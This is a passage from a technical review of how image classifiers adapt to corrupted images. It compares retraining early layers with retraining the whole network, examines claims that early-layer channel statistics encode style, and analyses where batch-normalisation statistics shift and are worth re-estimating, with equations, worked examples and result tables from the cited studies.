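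Undoing a blur takes a wide filter even when the blur itself is narrow. Suppose each pixel in a row picks up a fraction a of its left neighbour, so that the blurred value is zᵢ = xᵢ + a·xᵢ₋₁. The original value is then

$$x_i=z_i-a\,z_{i-1}+a^2z_{i-2}-a^3z_{i-3}+\dots$$

The sum continues to the edge of the image. A filter that covers only m pixels leaves an error of aᵐ times the value of a more distant pixel. With a = 0.5, a three-pixel filter leaves an error of 12.5% and a seven-pixel filter leaves less than 1%. With a = 0.9, a seven-pixel filter still leaves 48%. The network needs an even wider filter, because it must combine this inverse with the edge or colour pattern that the original filter detected.

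The experiments on real corruptions retrained a whole block, which can do much more than one layer. A block of a Wide ResNet-28-10 contains eight 3 × 3 convolutions, so each output can depend on a patch of 17 × 17 pixels, more than half the width of a CIFAR image. The ReLUs between the convolutions also allow nonlinear corrections. The first block can therefore repair more than Proposition 1 implies, but the proposition also does not explain why retraining that block should work better than retraining the next one.

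### Why retraining everything can do worse

Retraining the whole network doesn't always reach the solution that retraining the first layer does, even though it can change the same weights and more. In Theorem 1, Lee and colleagues construct a shift for which, with few target examples, retraining the first layer reaches zero loss, while the loss from retraining the whole network stays above zero throughout training.

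The proof drops the ReLU and uses one hidden unit, so f(x) = v(b·x), where v is a single number. The source inputs vary in only d_src of the d possible directions. Half of the target inputs come from the source distribution, and the other half lie in d_orth new directions at right angles to the old ones. One linear rule gives the correct output for all of them. The number n of labelled target examples has to satisfy

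$$10\,d_{\text{orth}}\log\frac{2}{\delta}<n<d_{\text{src}}$$

where δ is the permitted chance of failure. The lower limit makes it likely that the examples cover every new direction, and the upper limit ensures that they miss some of the old ones. With two new directions and δ = 5%, one needs at least 74 examples, and source data that vary in at least 75 directions.

The mechanism comes from Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. For this network, the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer is

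$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}=2v\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(v\,(b\cdot x_i)-y_i\bigr)\,x_i$$

The first layer's gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so training never changes how that layer responds to a direction missing from them. But the last layer's v multiplies every direction, so if v changes while the network learns the new directions, the outputs for the missing old directions change too, and b doesn't compensate.

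In an example with three inputs, the correct output is x₁ + x₂ + x₃. The source data vary only in x₁ and x₂, and the trained network has v = 1 and b = (1, 1, 0). The target examples are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), both with correct output 1. Retraining the first layer on them raises the third entry of b to 1, which makes the network correct for every input.

Retraining everything raises v along with that entry. Gradient descent in very small steps keeps v² − |b|² constant, here at −1, so training ends at v ≈ 1.19 and b ≈ (0.84, 1, 0.84). The network now gets both training examples right, but its output for (0, 1, 0), which was correct before retraining, has changed from 1 to 1.19. In the general proof, v could keep its old value only if the random starting weights had exactly the right size, which has probability zero.

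Theorem 1 proves that such a shift exists, but not that corruptions are shifts of this kind, and there is reason to think they aren't. A linear map can't increase the number of dimensions the inputs span. If the source inputs span d_src dimensions, so do the corrupted inputs Ax, but the target inputs in Theorem 1 span d_src + d_orth. No shift meets the conditions of both results, so neither proves that retraining only the first layer is better than retraining the whole network when the corruption is linear and reversible.

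Forgetting also works differently when a corruption affects every image. In Theorem 1, the first layer already handles the old directions correctly, so its response to them doesn't need to change. After a corruption such as blur, its response has to change in nearly all directions, including those that the examples miss. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, so 1,000 images cover less than a third of the directions, and a fully connected first layer could not learn the complete inverse of the corruption from them.

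A convolution avoids this difficulty because a 3 × 3 filter takes only 27 input values at a time, and each image contains about a thousand patches to learn from. Sharing one filter across all positions limits which inverses the first layer can represent, but it lets the layer learn those from a small number of images.

Kumar and colleagues drew a different practical conclusion from the mechanism, which was to train the last layer first and then the whole network. They fine-tuned pretrained networks on new tasks and tested them on images unlike those used for fine-tuning. Over ten datasets, average accuracy was 59% when they retrained everything from a random last layer and 66% when they trained only the last layer. The two-step method did best, about 10 points above retraining everything at once. A last layer that already fits the task needs to change little in the second step, so the earlier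 layers change less too. The mechanism is therefore a reason to avoid large changes at both ends of a network at once, but it doesn't determine which end to change.

Eastwood and colleagues found evidence that this matters in networks of ordinary design. They compared adapting all layers at once with adapting the first block and then unfreezing the others one by one. With five unlabelled images per class, the gradual schedule reached 78.0% accuracy on 13 shifts of handwritten characters, compared with 50.8% for adapting all layers at once. With 400 per class, the figures were 86.2% and 75.6%. The gradual schedule changed mainly the early layers, and its advantage shrank as data grew, as one would expect if it protects what the later layers have learned. On CIFAR-10-C the advantage was only 2.2 points.

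### Damage planted in a known place

With a real corruption, nobody knows in advance which part of the network needs to change. Lee and colleagues therefore added random noise to the weights of one chosen part of a ResNet-26 trained on CIFAR-10, then retrained each part in turn on clean images. The table gives the resulting accuracies.

| Part retrained | Noise in block 1 | Noise in block 2 | Noise in block 3 | Noise in last layer |
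|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 92.5 | 27.7 | 27.2 | 37.4 |
| Block 2 | 68.8 | 92.6 | 46.6 | 61.0 |
| Block 3 | 48.0 | 59.7 | 92.1 | 92.0 |
| Last layer | 33.7 | 34.8 | 62.0 | 91.8 |
| All layers | 87.8 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 91.3 |

Retraining only the damaged part restores accuracy to about 92% in every case. This is expected, because retraining that part could recover its original weights. When the noise is in block 1, retraining only that block gives accuracy 4.7 points higher than retraining the whole network. For the other parts, the advantage is at most 0.7 points, which is hardly more than the variation between runs.

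Noise in the last layer is the exception to the pattern, because retraining block 3 repairs it as well as retraining the last layer itself. A likely reason is that the last layer turns many features into only ten class scores. Let W be its original weights, W̃ the damaged ones, and h the original features of an image. Block 3 has to produce new features h̃ such that W̃h̃ = Wh. This gives ten equations with many more unknowns, so there are normally many solutions, and a large block directly before the last layer can learn one.

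The reverse repair, retraining the last layer to fix damage in block 3, is much harder and gives 62.0% accuracy. The last layer can only reweight the features it receives, and damage in block 3 can mix up or erase them first. Noise in block 1 leaves even less for the last layer to use, and retraining it gives 33.7%. Retraining earlier blocks doesn't generally make up for later damage either. When the noise is in block 2, retraining block 1 gives only 27.7%, probably because block 1 would have to produce outputs that a long series of scrambled nonlinear layers happens to turn into the right features.

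When the last layer is damaged, retraining block 3 scores highest, though only by 0.2 points, so a layerwise ablation would identify the wrong layer. When the first block is damaged (the first column of the table), retraining block 2 is almost 24 points worse than retraining block 1, while on CIFAR-10-C the gap was less than two points. Corrupted images therefore don't affect a network in the same way as damage confined to the first block.

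### The appeal to independent mechanisms

Lee and colleagues connect their results to the principle of independent causal mechanisms. As stated in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021), the principle is that the process that generates data consists of separate modules that do not influence or carry information about each other. The paper derives from this the hypothesis that a small change in the data usually comes from a change in only a few modules.

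Their example is altitude and temperature. Weather stations in Austria and Switzerland stand at different altitudes, but the physical link from altitude to temperature is much the same in both countries. Someone who models the distribution of altitudes, and then temperature given altitude, needs to change only the first part when moving from one country to the other, but would have to change both parts if they modeled temperatures first and then altitude given temperature.

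An image classifier resembles the second model because it works from effect (the image) to cause (the object). Schölkopf and colleagues themselves say that in a non-causal arrangement, many or all of the parts change together. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) adds that the whole model then needs fine-tuning. *Generalization in anti-causal learning* (2018) argues that the principle may justify expecting good generalisation from cause to effect, but not from effect to cause.

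Lee and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that a classifier learns to invert the generating process. But that would justify retraining a single part only if the layers undid the generating steps one at a time in reverse order, which ordinary training doesn't require. In *Unit-level surprise in neural networks*, Eastwood, Mason and Williams (2022) treat a network in which few modules need adapting as a goal not yet achieved. They argue that unexpected activations can show which few parameters to update, but they confirmed this only in simple settings.

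For corruptions, the argument doesn't need most of this. A corruption is the last step in producing an image, so undoing it is the first step in classifying the image, however the later layers are organised. If the corruption c is reversible, the correct classifier for the target images is f(c⁻¹(x)), where f is the old network. Proposition 1 is the linear case.

With noise, even this simpler argument fails, because many clean images x could have produced the same noisy image x′. The best prediction has to weigh them all:

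$$p(y\mid x')=\sum_x p(y\mid x)\,p(x\mid x'),\qquad p(x\mid x')\propto p(x'\mid x)\,p(x)$$

The factor p(x′|x) describes the noise, and p(x) describes how common each clean image is. Whether a thin bright line is noise or a cat's whisker depends partly on what cats look like, and the features that respond to whole objects are in the later layers. A first layer whose filters cover only small patches can't distinguish the two. This may partly explain why Kaplun and colleagues gained most on noise and glass blur when they retrained late units together with early ones.

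## Why are early layers said to carry the style of an image?

The idea comes from style transfer, a technique for redrawing a photograph in the style of a painting. Researchers found that simple statistics of a network's channels capture much of a painting's style. Later work found that the same statistics separate sketches from photographs in every block of a ResNet except the last. The term "early layers" is therefore loose, since the evidence covers most of the network.

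The style-statistics hypothesis uses this idea to explain why adapting early layers works well on corrupted images. It combines three claims:

- The mean and variance of a network's channels encode the style of an image.
- Style sits mainly in the early layers.
- A corruption is mainly a change of style.

If all these claims are true, adapting the early layers should recover most of the performance lost to the shift. But they come from different lines of research, and some have much better support than others.

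### Channel statistics and style

*A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015) introduced style transfer with VGG-19, a network trained to recognise objects. VGG-19 has 16 convolutional layers in five groups, and "conv4_2" means the second layer of the fourth group.

Gatys and colleagues first tested how much of an image they could rebuild from one layer's features. Starting from random noise, they changed the pixels by gradient descent until the new image produced the same features as the original. They recovered almost the exact pixels from the early layers, but only the objects and their arrangement, without the fine detail, from the later layers. They therefore used the features of conv4_2 to represent a photograph's content.

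For style they needed a description that ignores where things are in the picture, and they used the Gram matrix. If F_ik is the response of channel i at position k, its entries are

$$G_{ij}=\sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

An entry is large when channels i and j respond strongly at the same positions. Because the sum runs over all positions, shuffling them leaves the matrix unchanged.

Suppose one channel responds to vertical strokes and another to orange, and a painting has four positions. If both channels respond with (0, 2, 0, 2), the strokes are orange and the Gram matrix entry for the two channels is 8. If the orange channel responds with (2, 0, 2, 0) instead, the orange lies between the strokes and the entry is 0. Each channel has mean 1 and variance 1 in both cases, so the Gram matrix contains information that channel means and variances leave out.

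To restyle a photograph, Gatys and colleagues again started from noise and changed the pixels until the content features matched the photograph and the Gram matrices matched the painting. The result kept the layout of the photograph and took its colours and brushwork from the painting. They noted that the separation of content and style is incomplete, because usually no image matches both perfectly.

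It was unclear why a Gram matrix should capture style until Li, Wang and colleagues (2017) linked it to matching distributions in *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer*. They treated the channel values at each position as one sample, so an image with M positions gives M samples. They compared two sets of samples using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which converts each sample x into a list of features φ(x), averages the lists within each set, and takes the distance between the two averages.

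If φ(x) consists of all the products x_i x_j, its average over the positions is the Gram matrix divided by M. For a layer with N channels, where A is the painting's Gram matrix, the style loss of Gatys and colleagues is therefore

$$\frac{1}{4N^2M^2}\sum_{i,j}(G_{ij}-A_{ij})^2=\frac{1}{4N^2}\,\text{MMD}^2$$

Methods for handling distribution shift often work the same way, by making the features of target images follow the distribution of source features. Li and colleagues concluded that style transfer is a special case of this in which each data set is a single image.

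They then tried matching only the mean and standard deviation of each channel, an idea they took from AdaBN, an early form of BN re-estimation. This also transferred style well, and even matching the means alone gave comparable pictures. The orange strokes show what these simpler statistics could lose, but Li and colleagues matched five layers at once, and a channel in a later layer can respond specifically to orange strokes. Its mean then reflects how common they are. The evidence is a set of example pictures that the researchers judged by eye, so it shows that these statistics are enough for a convincing imitation, not that they contain everything about a style.

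Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, turned the same finding into a single operation. Adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN) takes a channel x of the photograph and gives it the mean and standard deviation of the same channel y in the painting:

$$\text{AdaIN}(x,y)=\sigma(y)\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}+\mu(y)$$

AdaIN computes μ and σ over the positions of one image, whereas batch normalisation computes them over a batch of images. Suppose a channel responds to a certain kind of brushstroke, and its values in the photograph are (0, 0, 0, 0, 5), with mean 1 and standard deviation 2. If the painting has mean 6 and standard deviation 4 in this channel, AdaIN changes the values to (4, 4, 4, 4, 14). The strongest response stays at the same position, but the channel is now active everywhere, as it is in the painting. A second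 network, the decoder, turns the altered features back into an image.

Huang and Belongie also tested whether these statistics capture more than contrast. They trained style-transfer networks with either batch normalisation or instance normalisation, which standardises each image separately. Instance normalisation made training much faster, even after they gave all the training images the same contrast. Its advantage was much smaller once they converted all the images to one style. But they converted them with a network trained on the style loss of Gatys and colleagues, so the experiment shows that instance normalisation removes what this loss measures, which may be only part of what people mean by style.

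*Neural Style Representations and the Large-Scale Classification of Artistic Style* (2016) reports that Gram matrices predict a painting's art-historical style reasonably well, but not as well as an ordinary network fine-tuned for the task. It concludes that the style Gram matrices capture is not quite the same as art-historical style.

### Which blocks separate styles

The claim about early layers rests on measurements by Pan, Luo and colleagues (2018), who studied networks that have to work on unfamiliar kinds of images. In *Two at Once*, they compared feature distributions at 17 points along a ResNet-50. To isolate appearance, they compared ImageNet photographs with Monet-style versions of the same photographs. The difference was largest in the early layers and shrank with depth. To isolate content, they compared two parts of ImageNet with different objects. This difference was largest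 in the late layers, but some of it was already present in the early ones.

Pan and colleagues designed IBN-Net around this pattern. One version, IBN-Net-a, uses instance normalisation in the first three of the four blocks, but only for half the channels in the layers concerned, to keep the content information there. Another, IBN-Net-b, applies it to all channels after the opening convolution, after block 1 and after block 2. They trained both on ordinary ImageNet photographs and then changed the appearance of the test images. The table gives the percentage of images each network misclassified.

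| Test images | ResNet-50 | IBN-Net-a | IBN-Net-b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 24.3 | 22.5 | 23.6 |
| Brightness raised by 50 | 28.2 | 25.5 | 23.8 |
| Contrast multiplied by 1.5 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 23.6 |
| Monet style | 54.5 | 51.6 | 50.5 |

IBN-Net-b is unaffected by the change in contrast, as expected. A convolution is linear, so scaling the contrast of an image scales each first-layer channel by the same factor, which instance normalisation then cancels.

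The Monet images are a better test of style, and they hurt IBN-Net-b almost as much as the plain ResNet-50, adding 26.8 points to its error compared with 30.2 for the ResNet-50. If the channel statistics of the early layers contained the style of an image, removing them at three early points should have helped far more. The remaining increase in error could come from aspects of style that means and variances don't capture, or from statistics in later layers. Converting a photograph to Monet's style may also erase details that the classifier needs.

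*Domain Generalization with MixStyle* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021) made the most direct comparison of blocks. It used PACS, a set of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, and plotted each image's channel means and standard deviations in two dimensions. The images clustered by type of picture after blocks 1, 2 and 3 of a ResNet, but by class after block 4.

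Their training method, MixStyle, is a variant of AdaIN. It gives the features of one training image a blend of its own statistics and those of another image:

$$\sigma_{\text{mix}}=\lambda\,\sigma(x)+(1-\lambda)\,\sigma(\tilde x),\qquad \mu_{\text{mix}}=\lambda\,\mu(x)+(1-\lambda)\,\mu(\tilde x)$$

The network still has to predict the class of the first image, so it should learn to ignore whatever the statistics encode. Zhou and colleagues applied the mixing after different blocks and tested the results on two tasks. For PACS, they trained a ResNet-18 on three of its four types of picture and tested it on the fourth. For person re-identification, they trained a ResNet-50 to find photographs of the same person from different cameras, then tested it on another data set. They scored this second task by mean average precision, where higher is better.

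| Blocks followed by mixing | PACS accuracy | Re-identification score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 19.3 |
| 1 | 80.1 | 22.6 |
| 1 and 2 | 81.6 | 23.8 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 82.8 | 22.0 |
| 2 and 3 | 81.7 | 20.6 |
| 1 and 4 | 76.3 | 11.1 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 75.6 | 10.2 |

Mixing after block 4 hurts performance on both tasks. Among the earlier blocks, the useful depth depends on the task, so the results don't single out the first. On PACS, where the shift is one of style, mixing after block 1 alone gains only 0.6 points, while mixing after blocks 2 and 3 gains 2.2. On re-identification, mixing after block 1 alone works better than mixing after blocks 2 and 3, and adding block 3 to blocks 1 and 2 lowers the score.

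A longer version of the work, *MixStyle Neural Networks for Domain Generalization and Adaptation* (2021), attributes the failure at block 4 to the close link between that block's statistics and the class labels. A ResNet's design makes this link almost inevitable. After block 4, the network averages each channel over all positions and passes only these channel means to the final classification layer, so training pushes them to differ between classes.

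Mixing these means replaces part of the evidence for the correct class with evidence from another image. Zhou and colleagues draw λ from a distribution concentrated near 0 and 1 and apply the mixing half the time. As a result, about one image in five reaches the classifier with means that come at least 90% from another image but keeps its own label. This would harm training regardless of which layers store style, so the result for block 4 is weak evidence that style fades gradually with depth.

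A more recent experiment has the same pattern and the same weakness. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes SICL, a method for judging how far to trust a prediction during test-time adaptation. SICL makes 20 variants of an image's features by adding random noise to the mean and standard deviation of each channel. It gives the prediction higher confidence when more of these variants lead to the same class. It then lowers the confidence if the prediction also stays the same when the content is damaged.

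Nam and colleagues normally make the variants in the first layer. In an ablation on all 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, they made them after each of the four ResNet blocks in turn and measured calibration error, which is the gap between the confidence assigned to predictions and the share that are correct. Blocks 1, 2 and 3 gave nearly the same error, and block 4 gave a much higher one. They attribute this to the larger amount of content in deep layers. But when the variants are made after block 4, the noise in the channel means goes straight into the classifier's input, which could also explain the higher error. The similar errors for the other three blocks give no reason to prefer the first.

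They also compared adding noise to the statistics with adding noise to the standardised feature maps, which they take to hold the content. Noise in the feature maps caused more than four times as much calibration error, which supports the view that the class depends less on the statistics than on the spatial pattern. The size of the difference means little, though, because the feature-map noise was as strong as the signal itself, while the noise in the statistics was scaled to the normal variation between images.

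Differences in appearance can also reach the last block. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Adaptation of Pre-Trained Networks for Domain Shift*, examined a ResNet-101 trained on computer-rendered objects. When they gave it real photographs, the features entering its last BN layer were clearly shifted from those of rendered images, and re-estimating the BN statistics did not fully remove the shift.

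### The layers used in style transfer

Papers that place style in the early layers often cite style transfer as evidence. Zhou and colleagues cite Huang and Belongie for the view that the "bottom layers" preserve style, and Nam and colleagues cite several style-transfer papers, including Huang and Belongie's, for the same point about "shallow layers". But the style-transfer methods use layers from much deeper in the network.

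Gatys and colleagues matched style using Gram matrices at conv1_1, conv2_1, conv3_1, conv4_1 and conv5_1, with equal weight on each. These are the 1st, 3rd, 5th, 9th and 13th of the 16 convolutional layers. They matched content at conv4_2, the 10th, so the deepest style layer comes after the content layer. Li and colleagues used the same five layers for style.

In the later version of their work, *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2016) explain that they matched style up to the high layers because this usually produces the most appealing pictures. Matching only the first layers copies colours and very small structures. Each deeper layer covers larger patches of the image and adds larger structures. Li and colleagues likewise found coarser textures in the deeper layers. Early layers therefore hold the fine-grained part of style, while longer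 strokes and larger patterns appear in the statistics of later layers.

Huang and Belongie apply AdaIN at a single point, after conv4_1, the 9th of VGG-19's 16 convolutional layers. Their style loss covers the first layer of each of the first four groups. They call everything up to conv4_1 the "first few layers", which may have contributed to the misunderstanding.

*Improved Style Transfer by Respecting Inter-layer Correlations* (2018) uses the shorthand when it summarises the method of Gatys and colleagues as matching the early layers to the style image and the higher layers to the content image. But later in the same passage, it correctly lists style layers up to the fifth group.

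Work on classifying paintings gives some independent support for the early layers. *Neural Style Representations and the Large-Scale Classification of Artistic Style* reports its best Gram-based results from the first three of five Gram matrices. In the usual VGG-19 set-up, these three come from layers with 64, 128 and 256 channels, and the other two from layers with 512. The larger matrices have many more entries and are easier to overfit, so the advantage of the first three may have little to do with which layers carry style.

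VGG-19 and ResNet-50 have different depths, but their layers can be roughly matched by the size of their maps. For an image 224 pixels wide, conv4_1 of VGG-19 produces 28 × 28 maps, as does block 2 of ResNet-50, and conv5_1 produces 14 × 14 maps, as does block 3. No convolutional layer of VGG-19 has maps as small as block 4's. By this comparison, style transfer used layers corresponding to blocks 1 to 3, where Zhou and colleagues found that the statistics separate types of picture. Those blocks and the opening convolution contain 40 of the 49 convolutional layers on ResNet-50's main path.

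Style transfer therefore supports the claim that channel statistics encode style, but it doesn't show that style is confined to early layers. Where a network encodes style could help explain why retraining its last block works poorly on corrupted images, but not why retraining the first block works better than retraining the second. That needs a further argument, for example that correcting an error early prevents it from spreading.

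### Corruption as a change of style

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, applied the idea to corrupted images. They built on Huang and Belongie's remark that batch normalisation (BN) centres a whole batch of images on a single style. If so, the stored BN statistics describe the style of the training images, and they no longer match the images when a corruption changes that style.

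Benz and colleagues measured batch normalization (BN) statistics in one randomly chosen layer of a ResNet-50. Two batches of different clean images had very similar statistics, and so did two batches of different noisy images. The statistics differed more between a clean batch and a noisy batch, even when both showed the same images. They concluded that the style of a batch determines its statistics much more than its content does.

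The test is weaker than it looks because a random ImageNet batch contains many classes, whose differences largely average out. Comparing a batch of dogs with a batch of cars would have been more informative. Zhang and colleagues came closer to this by comparing two sets of images from the same source, one with equal numbers of each class and one without. Standardising each set with its own statistics moved the two sets' features apart in the last BN layer and split the class "person" into two clusters. So BN statistics can depend on content, at least late in the network.

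The pooling over a batch also matters. For a batch of images of equal size, the variance in a BN layer is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{batch}}=\text{average of }\sigma_i^2+\text{variance of }\mu_i$$

where μ_i and σ_i² are the mean and variance of image i. The second term measures how much the images differ from one another, so a BN variance can change when the mixture of images changes, even if no image changes its style.

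Benz and colleagues used only Gaussian noise in this test, and noise raises a channel's variance whether or not one calls it a style. A stricter version of the claim would be that a corruption only rescales and shifts each channel, which normalisation can correct exactly. In the first layer, changes of brightness and contrast come close to this, but noise does not. If a channel contains independent noise with the same variance as the signal, standardising it restores the mean and variance, but half its variation is still noise and its correlation with the clean channel is only 0.71.

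The results of Benz and colleagues fit this distinction. They re-estimated the statistics of a ResNet-20 from 32 corrupted images and compared its accuracy with that of networks trained on each corruption, which gives a rough upper limit. The accuracies below are for the middle severity of CIFAR-10-C.

| Corruption | Unadapted | Statistics re-estimated | Trained on the corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
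| Brightness | 90.4 | 82.6 | 91.6 |
| Contrast | 80.6 | 80.6 | 91.6 |
| Snow | 76.7 | 70.4 | 90.0 |
| Glass blur | 51.2 | 62.5 | 87.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 33.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 |

The unadapted network already handles brightness well, so the almost eight points it loses there after re-estimation are probably due to estimating the statistics from so few images. This suggests that about 83% is the best this network can do when the statistics are re-estimated from 32 images. Contrast comes close to that level. Re-estimation helps most on Gaussian noise and glass blur, but accuracy on both remains about 20 points below that level. Networks trained on these two corruptions reach 87.6%, so the images still contain enough information to classify most of them correctly.

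The mean and the variance also don't behave like two parts of one style description. For the same ResNet-20, averaged over all corruptions and severities, replacing only the variances gave 79.3% accuracy, compared with 73.0% for replacing both and 68.2% for replacing neither. On ImageNet-C, replacing both raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 39.2% to 48.7%, but replacing only the means or only the variances lowered it.

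Benz and colleagues also trained networks with instance normalisation, which standardises each image separately, in place of batch normalisation throughout the network. This raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 74.0% to 83.2%, about the same as BN re-estimation, but lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C from 40.2% to 34.4%. The drop on ImageNet-C fits Pan and colleagues' view that instance normalisation should not extend to the last block, because it can remove information about the class along with the style.

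Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) found in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* that restyling training images with AdaIN can make classifiers more robust to corruption. This suggests another connection between style and corruption, though the restyling may help for unrelated reasons.

Benz and colleagues' most direct evidence on depth comes from an experiment on CIFAR-10-C. They divided each network into thirds and re-estimated the BN statistics in only one third. The table gives the average accuracy over all corruptions and severities.

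| Network | Unadapted | First third | Middle third | Last third | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 68.2 | 71.7 | 71.5 | 67.2 | 73.0 |
| ResNet-56 | 70.7 | 80.9 | 73.1 | 70.9 | 81.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 73.9 | 83.1 | 77.2 | 73.5 | 84.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 74.0 | 83.7 | 75.6 | 74.5 | 83.1 |
| VGG-19 | 72.9 | 82.4 | 72.5 | 72.8 | 81.0 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 78.4 | 82.1 | 83.8 | 79.1 | 86.8 |
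| ResNeXt-29 | 75.0 | 83.8 | 78.3 | 76.6 | 85.5 |
| DenseNet | 76.7 | 86.0 | 79.2 | 76.9 | 87.6 |

In six of the eight networks, re-estimating the statistics in only the first third of the layers gives more than four-fifths of the gain from re-estimating them in every layer, and in two of those six it gives a larger gain. Re-estimating the last third makes little difference in any of the networks. This is good evidence that early statistics matter for corrupted images, and it doesn't depend on labels or learning rates. It doesn't show that they matter because they hold style, since any disturbance in the image reaches the first layers first, and correcting it there gives all the later layers more normal inputs.

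The Wide ResNet-28-10 is an exception, because re-estimating statistics in its middle third gives a larger gain than in its first. Yet when Kaplun and colleagues repeated Lee and colleagues' experiment on a public model apparently of the same design, they confirmed that block 1 is the best single block to retrain with labels. The best place to re-estimate statistics may therefore differ from the best place to retrain weights, although the retraining experiments and those of Benz and colleagues divide the network differently and use different corruptions and severities.

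## Which layers' normalisation statistics does corruption change, and which are worth re-estimating?

Corruption changes the channel statistics of both early and late layers, but re-estimating the statistics of a few well-chosen layers can give nearly all the benefit of re-estimating them all. Late layers are riskier to re-estimate because, if the target images contain an unusual mix of classes, the new statistics can remove the differences between classes.

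### The changes that re-estimation cancels

BN re-estimation exactly cancels a corruption that multiplies every value in a channel by the same positive number a and adds the same number d. If the clean values z have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the corrupted values az + d have mean aμ + d and standard deviation aσ. Standardising the corrupted values with their own statistics gives

$$\frac{(az+d)-(a\mu+d)}{a\sigma}=\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}$$

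which is what the clean image would have given (leaving out the tiny constant ε).

Suppose a channel has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 on clean images, so standardisation turns a value of 3 into 1. A corruption that doubles every value and then subtracts 1 turns the 3 into 5 and gives the channel mean 3 and standard deviation 2. Standardising with the re-estimated statistics gives (5 − 3)/2 = 1, as before, while the stored statistics would give (5 − 2)/1 = 3. Re-estimation works without knowing the scale factor or the offset, because the measured mean and standard deviation already reflect both.

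Rehan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, use the same argument for networks that run on microcontrollers, which are small, low-power chips. To save computation, engineers merge each BN layer into the convolution before it, which leaves no stored mean or variance to replace. But the merged layer's clean output y still has mean β and standard deviation |γ| in each channel. FORGE keeps these two numbers and rescales the corrupted output ỹ to match them:

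$$\hat y=\frac{\tilde y-\bar\mu}{\bar\sigma}\,|\gamma|+\beta$$

Here μ̄ and σ̄ are running estimates from the target images. If ỹ = ay + d, they approach aβ + d and a|γ|, and ŷ then equals y. This correction is another form of BN re-estimation and works about equally well. On CIFAR-10-C at the worst severity, FORGE raised a ResNet-20's accuracy from about 50% to 71.3%, and ordinary re-estimation raised it to 70.7%.

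The cancellation requires a and d to be the same for every image. Suppose a clean channel has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a corruption adds 2 in half the images and subtracts 2 in the rest. The pooled mean is still 0, but the variance rises to 1 + 4 = 5. Re-estimation leaves each image shifted by 2/√5, or about 0.9, and shrinks the clean signal to less than half its original size.

A corruption can also mix channels without changing their means or variances. Suppose it turns two independent channels z₁ and z₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1, into (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. Both results still have mean 0 and variance 1, so re-estimating the statistics changes nothing, even though each channel is now an equal mix of the original two.

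A change that re-estimation can cancel must be corrected before the next convolution combines the channels. Suppose a corruption doubles channel h₁ and leaves h₂ alone, and the next layer computes h₁ − h₂. The clean inputs (1, 1) and (2, 2) both give 0, but their corrupted versions give 1 and 2. Because one clean value has become two different values, rescaling the later channel can't recover it. Correcting h₁ in its own layer would have prevented this. This is a reason to correct early statistics regardless of what early layers represent.

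In one channel in the second block of Rehan and colleagues' ResNet-20, Gaussian noise moved the mean by 1.8 standard deviations, and FORGE brought it back to within 0.06. But accuracy on images with Gaussian noise reached only 60.3%, compared with about 92% on clean images, because rescaling a channel doesn't remove the noise.

### Where the statistics change

The first evidence about depth came from photographs without artificial corruption. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Practical Domain Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2016) introduced AdaBN, which re-estimates the statistics of every BN layer. Li and colleagues first passed two photograph collections with the same classes, Caltech-256 and Bing image search results, through an ImageNet-trained Inception-BN network. For each batch of 64 images, they recorded the channel means and variances of one layer. A linear classifier could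 use these statistics to identify the batch's collection almost without error. The two collections formed separate clusters in both an early and a late layer, so Li and colleagues concluded that adapting the output layer alone would not be enough.

A classifier can separate two groups even when the difference is small, so separating them doesn't show how large the shift is in each layer. Li and colleagues measured the divergence between source and target statistics, where zero means no difference, on Office-31, which contains images of office objects from Amazon, a webcam and a digital SLR camera. From Amazon to the webcam, the divergence was 0.072 in an early layer and 0.061 in a late one. From Amazon to the SLR camera, it was 0.231 and 0.050. The early layer shifted more in both cases, but only slightly more in the first. AdaBN reduced all four divergences by at least two-thirds, but because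 it re-estimates every layer, the resulting accuracy can't show which layers were worth re-estimating.

Schneider and colleagues made similar measurements for corrupted images in 2020, on the ResNet-50 whose mCE re-estimation lowered from 76.7 to 62.2. One of their measures is a normalised Wasserstein distance, which for a single channel is

$$W^2=\left(\frac{\mu_t-\mu_s}{\sigma_s}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_s}-1\right)^2$$

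where s stands for source and t for target. A channel whose mean goes from 2 to 3 and whose standard deviation goes from 1 to 2 has W² = 1 + 1 = 2. Dividing by the source standard deviation matters, because otherwise the layers with the largest values, such as the first, would dominate the comparison.

The shift appeared mainly in the first and final layers, and two other distance measures gave the same result. It was largest in the downsampling layers. These are small convolutions at the start of each block that change the size or channel count of the input x, so that the network can add it to the correction F(x).

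They divided the network into stages with only a few BN layers each. They passed all 50,000 images of a corruption through the first stage and updated its statistics, repeating this once for every BN layer in the stage, and only then passed the results on to the next stage. The shift they measured in the final layers therefore remained after they had corrected the means and variances of all the earlier layers, so it was not just an early change of scale and offset carried through the network.

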